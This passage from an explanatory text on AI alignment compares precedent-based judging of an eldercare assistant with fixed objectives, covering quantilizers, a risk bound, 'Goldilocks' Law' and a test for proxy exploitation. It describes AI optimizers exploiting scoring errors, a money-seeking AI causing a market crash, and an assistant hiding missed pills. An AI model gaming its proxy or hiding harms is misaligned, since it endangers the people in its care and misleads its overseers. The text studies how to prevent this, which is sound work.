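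If a plan leads to the man's death, a later ruling can protect other people but not him. The assistant therefore needs a human decision before taking an irreversible action, even when a precedent seems to permit it.

### Limiting how hard the AI optimizes

Designers can also make the assistant search less aggressively. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger of ordinary maximizers with an AI that tries to make money on the stock market even if this causes a crash.

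A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those careful human carers would take. It ranks them by score and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$. The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 plans, with and without the rare mistaken bonus of 10.

| Choice | True value, normal errors only | True value, with rare bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score | 2.3 | 1.0 |
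| At random from the top 10 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| At random from the top 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| At random from all 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If all the errors are normally distributed, choosing from the top 10 instead of taking the highest score loses about a fifth of the value. If a few errors are very large, choosing from the top 10 gains about 70%, because a plan with the bonus has only a one-in-ten chance of being chosen. Designers rarely know in advance which kind of errors they have, so choosing from the top 10 may be a sensible compromise.

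A quantilizer also limits how much more likely a disaster can become. It makes each ordinary action at most $1/q$ times as likely, so if the carers' actions would cause a disaster with probability $\varepsilon$, the quantilizer's would do so with probability at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

If carers would make a fatal mistake once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer that chooses from their top 1% could make one as often as once in 1,000. That may still be far too often for a system with a million households. The guarantee also depends on ordinary actions being fairly safe. Wahi similarly points out that limiting how far a system may move from its starting behavior doesn't protect against scoring errors close to that behavior. If human carers routinely give families evasive answers, a quantilizer that imitates them could do the same.

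Marklund and colleagues prove that optimizing a proxy with some restraint can be better than optimizing it fully or not at all. Under their assumptions, even a proxy with very little information about what people want can improve on uninformed behavior if the AI optimizes it gently enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law." The law doesn't specify how gently to optimize, and a more restrained AI will miss some of the best plans.

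### When precedent does better than a fixed objective

Marklund and colleagues' lower bound on information applies to objectives defined over outcomes. A ruling such as "stay silent" is about an action, so the bound doesn't directly cover an assistant that checks each action against precedent. This is an advantage, because judges don't have to rank every possible future. But individually permitted actions can add up to a bad outcome. Judges might allow the assistant to keep one missed pill secret, and then another, although a month of missed pills could kill the man. So judges also need to rule on whole courses of conduct.

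Judging actions also has a drawback. Developers use outcome-based objectives partly because they want AI to achieve things that people don't know how to do. A judge can easily assess a reminder to take a pill, but she may not know whether each step in the search for a new dementia drug is a good one. Precedent could still limit how the AI treats patients during that search, but another objective would have to guide the research.

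Precedent should therefore do better than a fixed objective when the assistant has few options, refers unclear cases to people, and makes mistakes that others can see and reverse. Many everyday questions about family privacy meet these conditions. Precedent offers much less protection when a capable AI searches through long and unfamiliar plans. If developers train the AI to maximize the generalizer's score and then stop collecting rulings, that score becomes another fixed objective.

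Designers can test how much optimization a case base supports before they rely on it. They could have the assistant choose the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 plans, then ask judges who haven't seen the scores to rule on each choice from the full facts. If the judges approve fewer of the plans chosen from larger sets, the assistant has started to exploit the generalizer's errors, and designers should limit the search until they have more rulings. Judges can't detect their own errors this way, so designers should also follow up on some approved plans to see what happened to the people involved.
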